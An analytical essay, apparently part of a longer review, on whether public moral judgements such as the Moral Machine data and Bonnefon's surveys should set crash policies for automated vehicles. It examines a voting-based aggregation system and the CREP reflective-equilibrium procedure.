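# Setting a crash policy for automated vehicles from public moral judgements, and the lowest-common-denominator objection

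## Crash dilemmas and what the public has said about them

An automated vehicle drives itself, so its design determines how it responds to an emergency. Normally the aim is to avoid a crash. In a crash dilemma, every action open to the vehicle harms someone, so its program can only distribute harm. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a car whose brakes suddenly fail. If the car stays on course, it kills three elderly pedestrians, two men and a woman, who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its own three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Three people die either way, but the outcomes differ in who the victims are, whether they were obeying the law, and whether the car stayed on course or swerved.

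Cases like this descend from a puzzle in moral philosophy. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men at work on one and a single man on the other. She thought it obvious that the driver should steer towards the one man, and asked why a judge may not likewise frame an innocent man to save five hostages from a mob. She answered that the driver will injure someone whatever he does and should do the least injury he can, whereas the judge would injure one person to aid others. Judith Jarvis Thomson later named the puzzle the trolley problem, and philosophers have continued to devise variants of it.

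### Why someone has to set the rule beforehand

A human driver whose brakes fail has no time to deliberate. In *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) note that drivers' reactions in such moments are mostly fast and emotional, and that programming makes it possible for the first time to determine the outcome of an unavoidable accident in advance. Engineers cannot really avoid this choice, because even a car that always brakes in a straight line imposes harm on whoever is in front of it.

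Nobody knows how often crash dilemmas happen. Drivers who died in one cannot report it, as Awad and colleagues observe, and drivers who survived may never have noticed that they had a choice. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) argue in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* that with millions of vehicles on the road, even improbable events will occur, and that the program needs some rule for them in any case. A milder version of the same question comes up in ordinary driving, where harm is only possible and the vehicle's behaviour divides the risk among the people on the road.

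Bonnefon and colleagues name three groups who might set the rule: the people who buy the vehicles, the manufacturers, and governments. Leaving it to buyers would mean an adjustable setting, so one owner's car might protect its passengers regardless of the harm to others, while another's saves as many people as it can. The main alternative is a default, a single rule that all vehicles in a jurisdiction follow in a crash dilemma unless the law says otherwise. Lin (2014), in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, was an early opponent of adjustable settings. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory settings and defends having no ethics settings at all. Legislators have not settled the matter either. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, credits Germany with leading the world in regulating these vehicles through its Autonomous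 Driving Act of 2021, yet Paulo and colleagues describe the regulation of moral dilemmas as ambiguous.

A common argument against owner's choice is that it works out badly for the owners themselves. Suppose that a certain kind of crash always sets one passenger against ten pedestrians, and that a person is equally likely to be any of the eleven. Her chance of dying in such a crash is ten in eleven if every vehicle protects its passenger, and one in eleven if every vehicle minimises deaths. Before she knows which place she will occupy, she has every reason to want vehicles that minimise deaths. But her own purchase only affects the crashes in which she is the passenger, and in those the protective vehicle is better for her whatever others have bought. Every owner can reason in the same way, so they all buy protective vehicles and face the ten in eleven chance of dying. This is a prisoner's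 dilemma, in which each person's best individual choice produces a worse result for all of them, and a rule that binds everyone removes it.

The argument depends on the assumption of equal chances. Someone who drives everywhere and seldom walks will more often be the passenger, and in this example she gains from the common rule only if she is the passenger in fewer than half of the crashes of this kind that involve her. So the argument supports a single default for most people, but it doesn't show that everyone would agree to it.

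### The 2016 surveys

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys between June and November 2015 to test whether real people reason like the owners in that example. They recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, paid them 25 cents each, and excluded those who failed an easy question about the scenario they had just read (typically about 10%). They acknowledge that such participants do not necessarily represent the US population.

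| Survey | Participants | What participants considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | One passenger against ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger (95% confidence interval 69 to 82) |
| 2 | 451 | One passenger against 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of the sacrifice when it saved one pedestrian; approval rose with the number saved, to about the level of survey 1 |
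| 3 | 259 | Riding with another person, such as a family member | With a family member aboard, median likelihood of buying: 50 for a vehicle that protects its passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
| 4 | 267 | Dividing 100 points among types of program | A program that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for the participant's own |
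| 5 | 376 | Making the sacrifice a legal requirement | Average agreement below the midpoint in every scenario; the highest had a confidence interval of 33 to 46 out of 100 |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a vehicle under such a regulation | Median likelihood of buying: 59 without the regulation, 21 with it |

The 76% is the best-known number, but it answers only the narrow question of which action would be more moral when the choice is between one life and ten. Participants in the same survey also rated how vehicles ought to behave on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median was 85. Fewer participants, 67%, expected manufacturers to program vehicles to minimise casualties. If anything, participants expected vehicles to give too little weight to minimising casualties, and they weren't afraid of vehicles giving it too much.

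Participants in the third survey who imagined riding with a family member rated the sacrifice as less moral than those who imagined riding alone, but they still rated it above the midpoint of the scale. They were less willing to buy a car that would make that sacrifice. People would like other cars to minimise deaths while their own car protects them. Bonnefon and colleagues call this pattern a social dilemma, in which everyone is tempted to free-ride on the good behaviour of others.

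Regulation is the usual remedy for a social dilemma, but the last two surveys suggest it could backfire. Most participants disapproved of a law that required the sacrifice, and the prospect of one cut their interest in buying by almost two thirds. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an estimate that automated vehicles could eliminate up to 90% of traffic accidents. If a rule for rare dilemmas makes people put off buying the vehicles, the ordinary crashes that continue in the meantime could kill more people than the rule saves. This argument depends on purchase intentions stated in 2015 for a product people could not buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap reflects opinion at the beginning of a public issue and may not last.

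These results pose a more lasting difficulty for basing a default on public opinion. Participants gave different answers about what is moral, what they would buy, and what the law should require. A default based on the moral ratings would sacrifice the passenger to save ten pedestrians, one based on purchase intentions would protect the passenger, and one based on attitudes to regulation might impose nothing. Someone has to decide which question counts before public opinion can determine the default.

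Later experiments found that people's answers also depend on whose perspective they take. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, participants who took the passenger's perspective leaned towards sacrificing pedestrians, those who took the pedestrian's perspective leaned towards sacrificing passengers, and observers fell in between. The experiments in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* found a similar effect, but also considerable agreement. Even among participants who took the passenger's perspective, a majority would sacrifice the passenger to save two or more pedestrians.

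### The Moral Machine

These surveys each vary only a few features of a crash at a time. Real victims differ in age, sex, where they are standing and whether they are crossing legally. Combining a dozen such features gives millions of possible scenarios, too many for a sample of a few hundred people. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan therefore worked with others to build the Moral Machine, an online game that anyone could play. It opened in June 2016, and by December 2017 it had collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, in ten languages.

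The player sees two pictures of the same accident. An automated vehicle's brakes have failed, and it is certain to kill one group if it stays on course or another if it swerves. The player clicks on the preferred outcome. The program gives each group one to five members, drawn from twenty types of character: a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man, an elderly woman, a male and a female doctor, a male and a female athlete, a male and a female executive, a large man, a large woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

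A session consists of 13 of these two-way choices. Twelve of them test six dimensions, with two choices each for species, number of lives, age, gender, fitness and social status. The thirteenth is completely random. The program also varies three other dimensions in each of the twelve: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, illegally or without any signal. Awad and colleagues count 1,421,927 distinct scenarios for the first six dimensions, and the other three multiply this by 18 (two times three times three), which gives about 26 million.

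The program matches the groups closely. In an age dilemma, both sides have the same number of people, and each younger character faces an older one of the same sex, such as a boy against an elderly man. In a dilemma about numbers, one side has the same characters as the other plus one to four more. This matching isolates the effect of each feature well, but it also means that, outside the one random choice per session, no player had to weigh one child against two pensioners. The results rank people's preferences by strength but don't show how much of one people would give up for another, and a vehicle would need that information to handle such a mixed case.

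Players of the Moral Machine also could not choose an emergency stop, because the car's brakes had failed. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a review of research on automated vehicles, describes a different survey in which participants wanted the vehicle to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not that led to the best outcome.

**How to read an average effect.** The results take the form of an average marginal component effect for each dimension, or average effect for short. For age it is

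$$\Delta P = P(\text{spare the group} \mid \text{younger}) - P(\text{spare the group} \mid \text{older}),$$

averaged over everything else that varied in the scenarios. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the feature makes no systematic difference, as Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, explain. The effect for age is 0.49. It is tempting to read this as "49% of people prefer to save the young", which is wrong. In these dilemmas a younger group always faces an older one and the player spares exactly one of them, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If $p$ is the probability that players spare the younger group, then $p - (1 - p) = 0.49$, and $p$ is 0.745. Players spared the younger group in roughly three choices out of four.

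Even that is a share of choices, and it doesn't show how opinion divides among people. The average effect would be the same whether three quarters of the players always spared the young and the rest always spared the old, or every player spared the young three times in four, depending on the other details. It also applies only to scenarios in which the two groups differ. Awad and colleagues expect that if they had given equal weight to scenarios with similar groups on both sides (men against men, say), the effects for species, age, gender, fitness and status would have been about half as large.

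Paulo and colleagues list the nine effects as numbers. The last column below shows each as a share of choices, calculated the same way as for age.

| Players preferred to spare | Average effect | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| The young over the elderly | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| People crossing legally over people crossing illegally | 0.35 | 67.5% |
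| People of higher status over people of lower status | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| The fit over the large | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Whoever survives if the car stays on course | 0.06 | 53% |

With 35.2 million decisions in this analysis, the statistical error is tiny (0.0008 for age), but it applies only to the people who chose to play, who are not a representative sample of any country. Players also could not answer that the vehicle should treat both groups equally.

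None of the preferences is close to unanimous. Players spared the pets in about a fifth of the choices between humans and pets, perhaps because of other features of the scene, such as people crossing against the signal, and perhaps because some players weren't answering seriously. Awad and colleagues also compared each character with an ordinary adult. Players spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most often. They spared the cat least often, followed by the criminal and then the dog.

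Awad and colleagues picked the three strongest of the nine preferences, for sparing humans, more lives and the young, and offered them as "building blocks" for discussing how machines should behave. They thought the preferences for sparing pedestrians and for staying on course were too weak to matter much for policy. They also found that the weight people give to some of the other preferences, including those based on status and gender, varies considerably between countries.

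The rules that Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed in 2017 agree with only one of the three building blocks. The commission also put human life before animal life, but it left open whether a vehicle may sacrifice a few people to save many. It prohibited any distinction by personal features such as age, which directly conflicts with the third building block, the preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues wrote that policymakers need not follow public opinion on this point, but that those who refuse to give children special status will have to explain why and should expect a backlash when an automated vehicle sacrifices a child.

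### What the judgements might be used for

Researchers have long used the data as a benchmark. Ng and Kasneci (2026), for example, use them in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* to check whether language models that control robots respond to differences between countries in whom people would help first. They treat the data as a record of statistical tendencies and explicitly not as a prescription. Using the data to set a default for vehicles would go further, because it would turn what people tend to choose into a requirement for every car in a jurisdiction.

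The car with the failed brakes shows why that step is hard. Few people would object to a default that spares people before animals and more people before fewer, but it would not settle this case, because three people die either way. Settling it requires a more contested preference. The preferences for sparing the young and those who cross legally both favour the passengers, so the car would stay on course and kill the three elderly pedestrians. The German commission's ban on distinctions by age would rule out the first of these preferences. The questions are therefore whether judgements like those in the Moral Machine may set the default, and whether the result could be more than a lowest-common-denominator rule, which contains only what most people already agree on.

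Some would let the public's judgements decide by vote. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes such a system, which draws on the choices of 1.3 million Moral Machine players. Others would use the judgements more selectively. The procedure in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* screens them for bias and keeps those that several ethical theories also support. Still others deny that public preferences have any authority over who should live. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) makes a similar complaint, that researchers who use the Moral Machine as a benchmark are treating survey data as a proxy for moral facts.

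## First position: let the public's judgements decide by vote

Programming a vehicle with the correct ethical principles requires a precise statement of them, which philosophers have not produced despite centuries of argument. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Procaccia and colleagues treat this as the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions. Drawing on earlier work on fairness in machine learning, they say that when the true principles are out of reach, we must use an approximation "as agreed upon by society". They argue that society can do this even if people continue to disagree about crash dilemmas, by aggregating their separate judgements into one collective choice. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, provides many ways to do that.

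In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) argue that combining people's moral judgements may also produce better judgements than any individual's, so a machine trained on them might do more than match human morality, which some researchers had worried was the limit. They reason that one person's idiosyncratic mistakes are "washed out in the aggregate". If one voter is too harsh on people who cross against the signal and another is too lenient, their average may be about right. Averaging only helps, though, if the mistakes don't mostly lean the same way.

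Ariel Procaccia, one of the computer scientists who built the voting system, has also defended it on democratic grounds. In The Outline's *What would the average human do?*, he says that the promise of the research depends on whether one thinks democracy is the right approach to the problem, and calls himself "a big believer in it". Someone who accepts this argument doesn't need to think that the majority is usually right about crashes, only that the public is entitled to decide. But then it matters a great deal who voted. A crowd of volunteers, like the people who came across the Moral Machine website and played, may be good enough if the aim is accuracy and their mistakes cancel out. If the aim is to respect the public's right to decide, the voters ought to be the public, and they ought to know that they are making policy.

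A vote has a clear advantage over more cautious ways of using the same judgements because it gives an answer in every case, including that of the car with failed brakes. Conitzer and colleagues mention an alternative in which a machine would use only the values that all people share. That would be a pure lowest-common-denominator rule, and it would give no guidance wherever people differ. A vote therefore avoids the objection that a rule made from public judgements will contain too little to settle anything, but it is still open to the objection that the rule may be mistaken.

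Noothigattu and colleagues also limit the vote to cases where every technical means of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't determine what to do. They hope that legislators and ethicists will add principles over time. Those principles wouldn't have to cover every situation, because the vote would remain as a fallback.

### Deciding or advising

The Moral Machine's creators built it to find out how people make these decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues later realised that the same data could be used to automate them, and developed the voting system. Three members of the Moral Machine team (Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza and Iyad Rahwan) also worked on the voting system. But when the team writes about policy, it gives the public's judgements a much smaller role than the voting system does.

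Awad and colleagues wrote in their 2018 report of the experiment that public preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy", and that policymakers should not take the data as the final word even on what society prefers. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) say more firmly that policy experts should settle ethical trade-offs, rather than a referendum. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, the team rejects handing the preferences to engineers to code into vehicles.

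The team collected the judgements anyway, mostly for a practical reason. People may refuse to use vehicles whose rules they dislike, and policymakers can't prepare for that without knowing what the public thinks. An online experiment partly avoids the weaknesses of the usual ways of finding out. Public comment periods mostly attract people who already follow the subject, and opinion polls often record an answer without the reasons behind it.

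The team also answers the objection that people in a real emergency would not act as they say they would. It replies that the purpose is to find out what people think is best when they consider the matter calmly, not to predict how drivers would act.

The team also suggests giving the public more than an advisory role by using its preferences as a tiebreaker when experts cannot agree. Their example is the German ethics commission, which recommended programming vehicles to reduce the number of injuries but also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. It is hard to see how an engineer could follow both instructions when one person's death would save three, and public opinion could decide which to follow. Freedman and colleagues took a similar approach in medicine. They asked 289 online workers to compare eight simplified types of kidney patient, and used the answers to choose among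 matchings of donors and patients that all achieved the maximum number of transplants.

Even a tiebreaker decides the outcome whenever there is a tie. In the kidney case, the number of transplants comes first, and the public's answers matter only after that. In crash dilemmas, though, experts are most likely to be split over the same questions that divide everyone else, such as age and whether numbers count. If policymakers regularly used the data to break those ties, the public's judgements would decide the most contested part of the default, and the modest version would be close to the strong one. If they only read the data and then made up their own minds, the modest version would be easy to defend, but it wouldn't produce a default.

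### How the voting system works

The system of Noothigattu and colleagues produces a crash policy in four steps. The first is to collect choices between pairs of outcomes, ideally a few dozen from each voter. The system represents each outcome as a list of numbers. For the Moral Machine data, the list has 23: the number of characters of each of the twenty types, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

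No voter sees more than a minute fraction of the possible dilemmas, so the second step is to learn what each voter would say about the others. The system estimates a preference vector for each voter, written $\beta$, with one weight for every feature. To score an outcome $x$, it multiplies each feature by the voter's weight for it and adds up the results, which gives $\beta \cdot x$. Since people don't answer with perfect consistency, the model adds some random noise to each score. The probability that the voter prefers $x$ to $z$ is then

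$$P(x \text{ preferred to } z) = \Phi(\beta \cdot (x - z)),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It converts a difference in scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If $x$ scores one point more than $z$, it is 84%, and if $x$ scores two points more, it is about 98%. The computer looks for the weights that make the voter's actual answers as probable as possible. This search has no false peaks to get stuck on, which is why the researchers could run it for more than a million people.

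A vehicle in an emergency has no time to consult a million preference vectors. The third step therefore replaces them with their average,

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of voters. This is a compromise. Ideally the single model would reproduce the whole split of opinion among the voters for any set of options, but Noothigattu and colleagues found no straightforward way to compute such a model. They settled for one that matches the voters' average scores as closely as possible, and proved that the average vector does this best.

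In the fourth step, the vehicle calculates the score $\hat{\beta} \cdot x$ for each outcome it can still bring about and selects the outcome with the highest score. This takes a few dozen multiplications per option, which a car's computer can easily do in time.

### An example with three voters

Suppose only two features matter, the number of lives saved and the number of children among them. A vehicle can save either two adults, outcome (2, 0), or one child, outcome (1, 1). The last column of the table shows how likely each of three voters is to choose to save the adults, according to the formula above.

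| Voter | Preference vector | Score for two adults | Score for one child | Probability of choosing the adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 79% |
| B | (0.6, −0.4) | 1.2 | 0.2 | 84% |
| C | (0.2, 2.9) | 0.4 | 3.1 | 0.3% |
| Average vector | (0.6, 0.9) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 38% |

A and B would save the adults and C would save the child, so a majority vote would save the adults. But the average vector gives the child a score of 1.5 and the adults 1.2, so the vehicle saves the child. The outcome changes because C gives children a weight of 2.9. With the other numbers unchanged, any weight above 2.0 would let C override A and B.

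One could defend this result, since C cares far more about children than A and B care about numbers, and perhaps a collective decision should reflect how strongly people feel as well as how many of them there are. But C prevailed because of the size of C's learned weights, which doesn't only measure how much C cares. The model assumes the same amount of random noise for everybody, so it gives larger weights to a voter who always answers the same way than to one who wavers, even if they care equally. Also, when a preference vector already predicts all of a voter's answers correctly, doubling every weight makes those answers more probable still, so the answers alone can't determine how large the weights should be.

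*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) defines two standards that help to describe what averaging preserves and what it loses. Pareto optimality requires that if every voter prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too. Averaging meets this standard in terms of the voters' scores, because if every voter scores the adults higher, so does the average vector. Pairwise majority consistency requires the collective ranking to agree with the majority on every pair of options. The example violates it. So the system will respect a unanimous public, but it may overrule a majority, which is an odd property for something its designers present as a vote. (Averaging can also be unfair to minorities.)

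### The theorem, and whose votes it covers

Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. Plurality counts first choices, the Borda count gives points for each position in a voter's ranking, and Copeland's rule counts how many rivals an option beats head to head. If the choice of rule changed who died, someone would have to justify that choice. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that their system avoids this problem. Under the averaged model, the option with the highest score wins or ties for first place by every voting rule that meets two mild conditions.

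The first condition is that the rule is monotonic, which means that moving an option up in some voters' rankings can never hurt it or help a rival. The second is that the rule is neutral, which means that it treats all options alike, so swapping the names of two options on every ballot swaps their results. The rule must also treat all voters alike. Plurality, Borda, Copeland and most other familiar rules meet these conditions.

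If option *a* has a higher score than option *b* in the averaged model, then any ranking with *a* above *b* gets at least as many votes as the same ranking with *a* and *b* exchanged. Suppose that a monotonic and neutral rule nevertheless elects *b* and rejects *a*. Some ballots with *a* above *b* may have no counterpart with the two exchanged. If we exchange *a* and *b* on these surplus ballots, *b* only moves up and *a* only moves down, so a monotonic rule must still elect *b* and reject *a*. But the ballots are now the original ones with the two names exchanged, so a neutral rule must elect *a*. This is a contradiction, so no such rule exists.

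A voting rule can be inconsistent, changing its winner when losing options are removed. Suppose that half the voters rank five options in the order *x, u, v, y, w* and the other half in the order *y, w, x, u, v*. The Borda count, which gives four points for first place down to none for last, elects *x*. If *u* and *v* drop out, it elects *y*, although no voter had ranked *u* or *v* first. A vehicle that followed such a rule could kill different people because a third manoeuvre, which it would never have selected, had become impossible. Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that this can't happen when the Borda count or Copeland's rule is applied to their averaged model, because an option's score in that model doesn't depend on which other options are available.

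These mathematical advantages are real, but they are properties of the averaged model and not of the people who voted. In the example, the averaged model describes an imaginary electorate in which everybody has the preference vector (0.6, 0.9) and differs from the others only by chance. With only two options, every reasonable voting rule amounts to a majority vote. About 62% of the imaginary electorate would save the child, but a majority of the actual voters, A, B and C, would save the adults. The theorem removes the need to choose a voting rule only after averaging has replaced disagreement between people with random variation around a single view, so it doesn't answer objections to the averaging itself.

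### What the tests measured

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the learning and averaging steps on simulated voters, whose true preference vectors they had set themselves. They then applied the method to 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 Moral Machine players, learning a preference vector for each player and averaging them all.

To test the learning step, the researchers replaced the voters' true vectors with vectors learned from their answers and measured how often the collective winner stayed the same. The basic version had 20 voters, ten features and five options, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time. They then changed one setting at a time.

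| Simulation | Accuracy with 30 comparisons per voter | Accuracy with 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters instead of 20 | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| Three options instead of five | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features instead of ten | 74.6% | 88.2% |

Accuracy rises with the number of voters, which gives some support to the idea that errors cancel out. But the only errors were random ones, because the simulated voters answered according to the same formula that the system then fitted to their answers. The last row is the most relevant to the Moral Machine, which has 23 features and only about 14 answers per voter, less than half the smaller number tested. Having far more voters may partly make up for this, but the simulations don't show how much.

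On the real data the researchers could test only the averaging step. Nobody knows what 1.3 million people would actually choose in new dilemmas, so they could not test the learning step and took the learned vectors as given. For each of 3,000 test cases, they repeatedly picked a voter at random and drew a ranking of the options from that voter's model, then worked out the Borda winner from all the rankings. The average vector gave the highest score to the same option in 98.2% of cases with two options, and the figure fell gradually to 95.1% with ten.

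The example with A, B and C would count as a failure in this test. If we average the three voters' probabilities of choosing the adults, the adults get 54% of the modelled votes, while the average vector selects the child. The 98.2% means that such reversals were rare in the test cases, which is good evidence that averaging rarely changes the outcome overall. It may be weaker evidence about the cases people argue over, because any method of combining votes will look accurate when most voters want the same thing. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, also worked with Moral Machine data, with one model per country. They found that options drawn at random typically lead to very similar preferences across countries, so they had to construct options on which the countries disagreed.

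These percentages measure how faithfully the system reproduces votes, not whether its decisions are morally correct. On the real data, the votes are themselves modelled, and the researchers could not check them against the players' actual opinions. A system that averaged the views of a bigoted public would score just as well. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, similarly told The Outline that the method makes a machine ethical or unethical only in the way that large numbers of people are. Noothigattu and colleagues believe that the system can arguably make "credible" decisions. Procaccia told the same outlet that the system was a proof of concept and not ready for deployment.

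### Limitations its designers acknowledge

Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses, and think at least some are faults of this first implementation that a better one could fix.

The most technical problem is that each voter gives too few answers. With 14 answers and 23 weights to estimate, many quite different preference vectors will usually fit a voter's choices equally well. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) offers a partial remedy. Its model assumes that the preference vectors of people in one group, such as a country, cluster around a group average, and that some weights go together, so that someone who especially values babies probably values pregnant women too. One person's answers then help to estimate other people's weights. Kim and colleagues trained the model on the first eight answers of up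 to 128 players and used it to predict the next five. Its accuracy improved as they added players, while a model that treated each player in isolation didn't improve. Players also took longer over the dilemmas that the model classed as close calls, which suggests that the estimated weights correspond to something in how people think.

When a player has given only a few answers, this remedy fills the gaps with the group's average, which makes a dissenter look more conventional than she is. That is a significant distortion in an exercise meant to find out what each person thinks, even if the remedy improves the predictions overall.

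Others have avoided the problem by changing who counts as a voter. Chandak and colleagues considered individual models too inaccurate and let each of 197 countries vote as a unit. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) does the same with 137 countries, each represented by a vector of 24 weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) keeps individual voters but includes only those with between 100 and 500 answers. These choices are sensible for research on voting methods but would be hard to justify for setting a default. Voting by country gives a small country as much say as a large one, and requiring 100 answers leaves the decision to enthusiasts who played at least eight sessions of the crash-dilemma game.

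Collecting more answers from each person may not be enough if the answers change. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a study in which participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, in ten sessions that repeated some of the comparisons. Their answers were unstable, and models trained on different sessions made significantly different predictions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports a larger study of the same kind, with 1,227 participants after attention checks and five sessions, in which answers to some repeated comparisons were more stable than others. Averaging should correct for random variation in people's answers, but if people are changing their minds, a preference vector learned in one session may be out of date by the next. Both studies concern kidneys, and choices about crashes could be more stable, but most Moral Machine players answered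 too few questions for anyone to tell.

Noothigattu and colleagues also concede that players may be poorly informed or not think for long, but they expect much of this noise to cancel out in the later steps. They point to a project in which the voters were informed and took their time. 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, has to decide which of hundreds of organisations should receive each food donation. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees voted through a system of the same design. Many answered as many as 100 questions, and the models of these voters predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

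This is the best evidence that the method can work, and it suggests that the method needs voters who know the subject, have a stake in the outcome and are willing to answer many questions. A food charity can assemble such a group. In crash dilemmas, everyone who uses the roads has a stake, and few of them will answer 100 questions about whom a car should kill. A government could recruit a smaller representative panel and give its members time and information. That would keep the four steps, but the strength of the case would then depend on the quality of the panel instead of the millions of votes.

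The choice of features is contentious in a different way. The learned vectors contain weights for sex, profession, fitness and social position, and the average vector applies them. When The Outline asked Procaccia whom the system would kill in simple cases, he said it would kill one person to save two, a homeless person to save someone who is not homeless, and a criminal to save someone who is not a criminal. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should influence who lives and who dies.

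The designers could delete those features, and the system would work just as well without them. But the votes can't determine which features to delete. The players favoured people of higher status, so a designer who removes status is overruling them on moral grounds, using at least one ethical principle that doesn't come from the vote. The designers' plan to add legal and ethical principles over time allows for this, but it weakens the original argument that we need a vote because no such principles are available. A defender can reply that a few principles, such as a ban on discrimination by social status, are much less controversial than a complete theory of whom to save, and that the vote is only needed for what they leave open. I think most people would find that reply reasonable, but it turns the proposal into a mix of voting and independent principles.

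The features are also too coarse. Every outcome in the data is certain, so the features don't include the probability that a person will die or the severity of an injury. Suppose a vehicle can either swerve, with a 30% chance of killing a cyclist, or brake, with a 60% chance of breaking its passenger's leg. An engineer could extend the system by multiplying each outcome's score by its probability. But no player ever judged such a gamble or said how many broken legs are as bad as a death, so the vehicle would be following the engineer's assumption about what the public would have said.

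## Second position: keep only the public judgements that ethical theories support

A designer who deletes social status from the voting system relies on a moral principle that did not come from the votes. The second position allows such principles from the start. Practical ethicists Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane, of Oxford and Melbourne, outlined it in 2019 and presented it in full in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (2021). Under CREP, a public judgement may shape the default only if it survives screening for bias and several ethical theories support it.

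Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane worry about a plain vote mainly because of preferences that the Moral Machine never tested, such as favouring one's own ethnic or religious group. Smaller studies have found that many people favour compatriots over foreigners in trolley cases, and that some discriminate by race or social class. If the game had included those features, the voting system would have learned weights for them too. Savulescu and his colleagues think it is obvious that policy should ignore a preference for one's own ethnic group, however strong.

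Paulo and colleagues are also wary of leaving the public out. Ethical theories give conflicting answers to crash dilemmas, so a policymaker who consulted only theories could pick whichever one matched her existing opinion. The theories also rest partly on intuitions that a small number of philosophers have about cases. Paulo and colleagues add that research has not found professional philosophers' moral intuitions to be more reliable than other people's, so it is hard to justify counting philosophers' intuitions while excluding everyone else's.

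### Rawls's method and how CREP changes it

CREP adapts a method that John Rawls outlined in 1951, which philosophers now call reflective equilibrium. A person begins with her considered judgements about particular cases, the ones she makes when she knows the facts, is impartial and has tried to overcome her prejudices. She then looks for general principles that would explain those judgements.

Foot's two cases show why this can take several rounds. Someone who thinks the tram driver should steer towards the one man might adopt the principle that we should always minimise deaths. But that principle implies that the judge should frame an innocent man to save five hostages, which she thinks is wrong. She can give up her opinion about the judge or revise the principle, for example by adding Foot's distinction between injuring people and failing to aid them. She keeps adjusting until her judgements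 and principles fit together. In the "wide" version of the method, they must also fit relevant background theories, including scientific ones.

This method gives one person a justification for her views. Someone who starts from different judgements may end up with different principles, so the method is unlikely to produce the single rule that a default requires. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane therefore change most of its parts.

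| | Reflective equilibrium | CREP |
|---|---|---|
| Whose judgements | The deliberator's own | The general public's |
| Who deliberates | In practice, mostly professional ethicists | Policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientific experts and members of the public |
| Which theories | Mainly those the deliberator already accepts | Several competing theories, along with guidelines and declarations |
| What can change | Judgements and principles, repeatedly | Mainly which judgements to keep |
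| Result | Justified judgements and principles | A policy to put before the democratic process |

The biggest change from Rawls's method is that CREP keeps the theories fixed. Rawls's deliberator can discover that a principle is wrong because it clashes with too many of her judgements. CREP's deliberators only check how well a public judgement fits each theory, and don't try to find out which theory is correct.

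### The procedure from survey to policy

CREP begins with data on public judgements, and the people running it first have to discard some of it. A judgement shouldn't count if it changes with the participant's mood, the order of the questions or an irrelevant detail of wording. Participants should understand the scenario and have time to think about it, and the sample should reflect the whole population.

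Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane also want to compare what people say with what they do. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive that diagnosis do so. Those surveys alone would therefore be a poor basis for policy.

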